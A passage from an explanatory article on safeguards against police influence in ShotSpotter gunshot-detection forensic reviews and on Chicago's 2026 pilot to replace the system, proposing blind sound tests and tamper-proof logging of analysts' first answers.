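SoundThinking doesn't appear to require any of these safeguards in its forensic reviews. The closest known step came in 2022, when it removed the algorithm's confidence score from real-time review. The company already keeps an audit trail of searches for missed shots, so logging what the police said would be a fairly small addition.

No standards body appears to have set rules for shielding gunshot reviewers from police expectations. General accreditation wouldn't necessarily protect them. Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their examiners, but Hundl and colleagues note that in most of these tests, the examiners know they are being tested.

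Chicago has an unusually good opportunity to ask for more. The city stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, and in October 2026 its chief procurement officer announced a pilot of public safety technologies "including gunshot detection systems", according to Hecke (2026), in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side* (2026) reports that the pilot would cover six police districts. The city is changing the plan, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

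On November 18, the city council set a 30-day deadline for the procurement officer, who must either choose a vendor to replace ShotSpotter by then or tell the council why that hasn't happened (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city does not appear to have announced any requirement for blind review, a log of police contacts or a test with known sounds.

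If the pilot only counts how many alerts police confirm, it will leave Chicago with the same uncertainty it had about ShotSpotter. The city could instead fire guns and set off firecrackers in the six districts without telling the vendor when, and make payment depend partly on the results. The contract could also require forensic analysts to record their first answers, in a form that can't be changed, before they hear from a detective. Both terms would be easier to get before the city signs.
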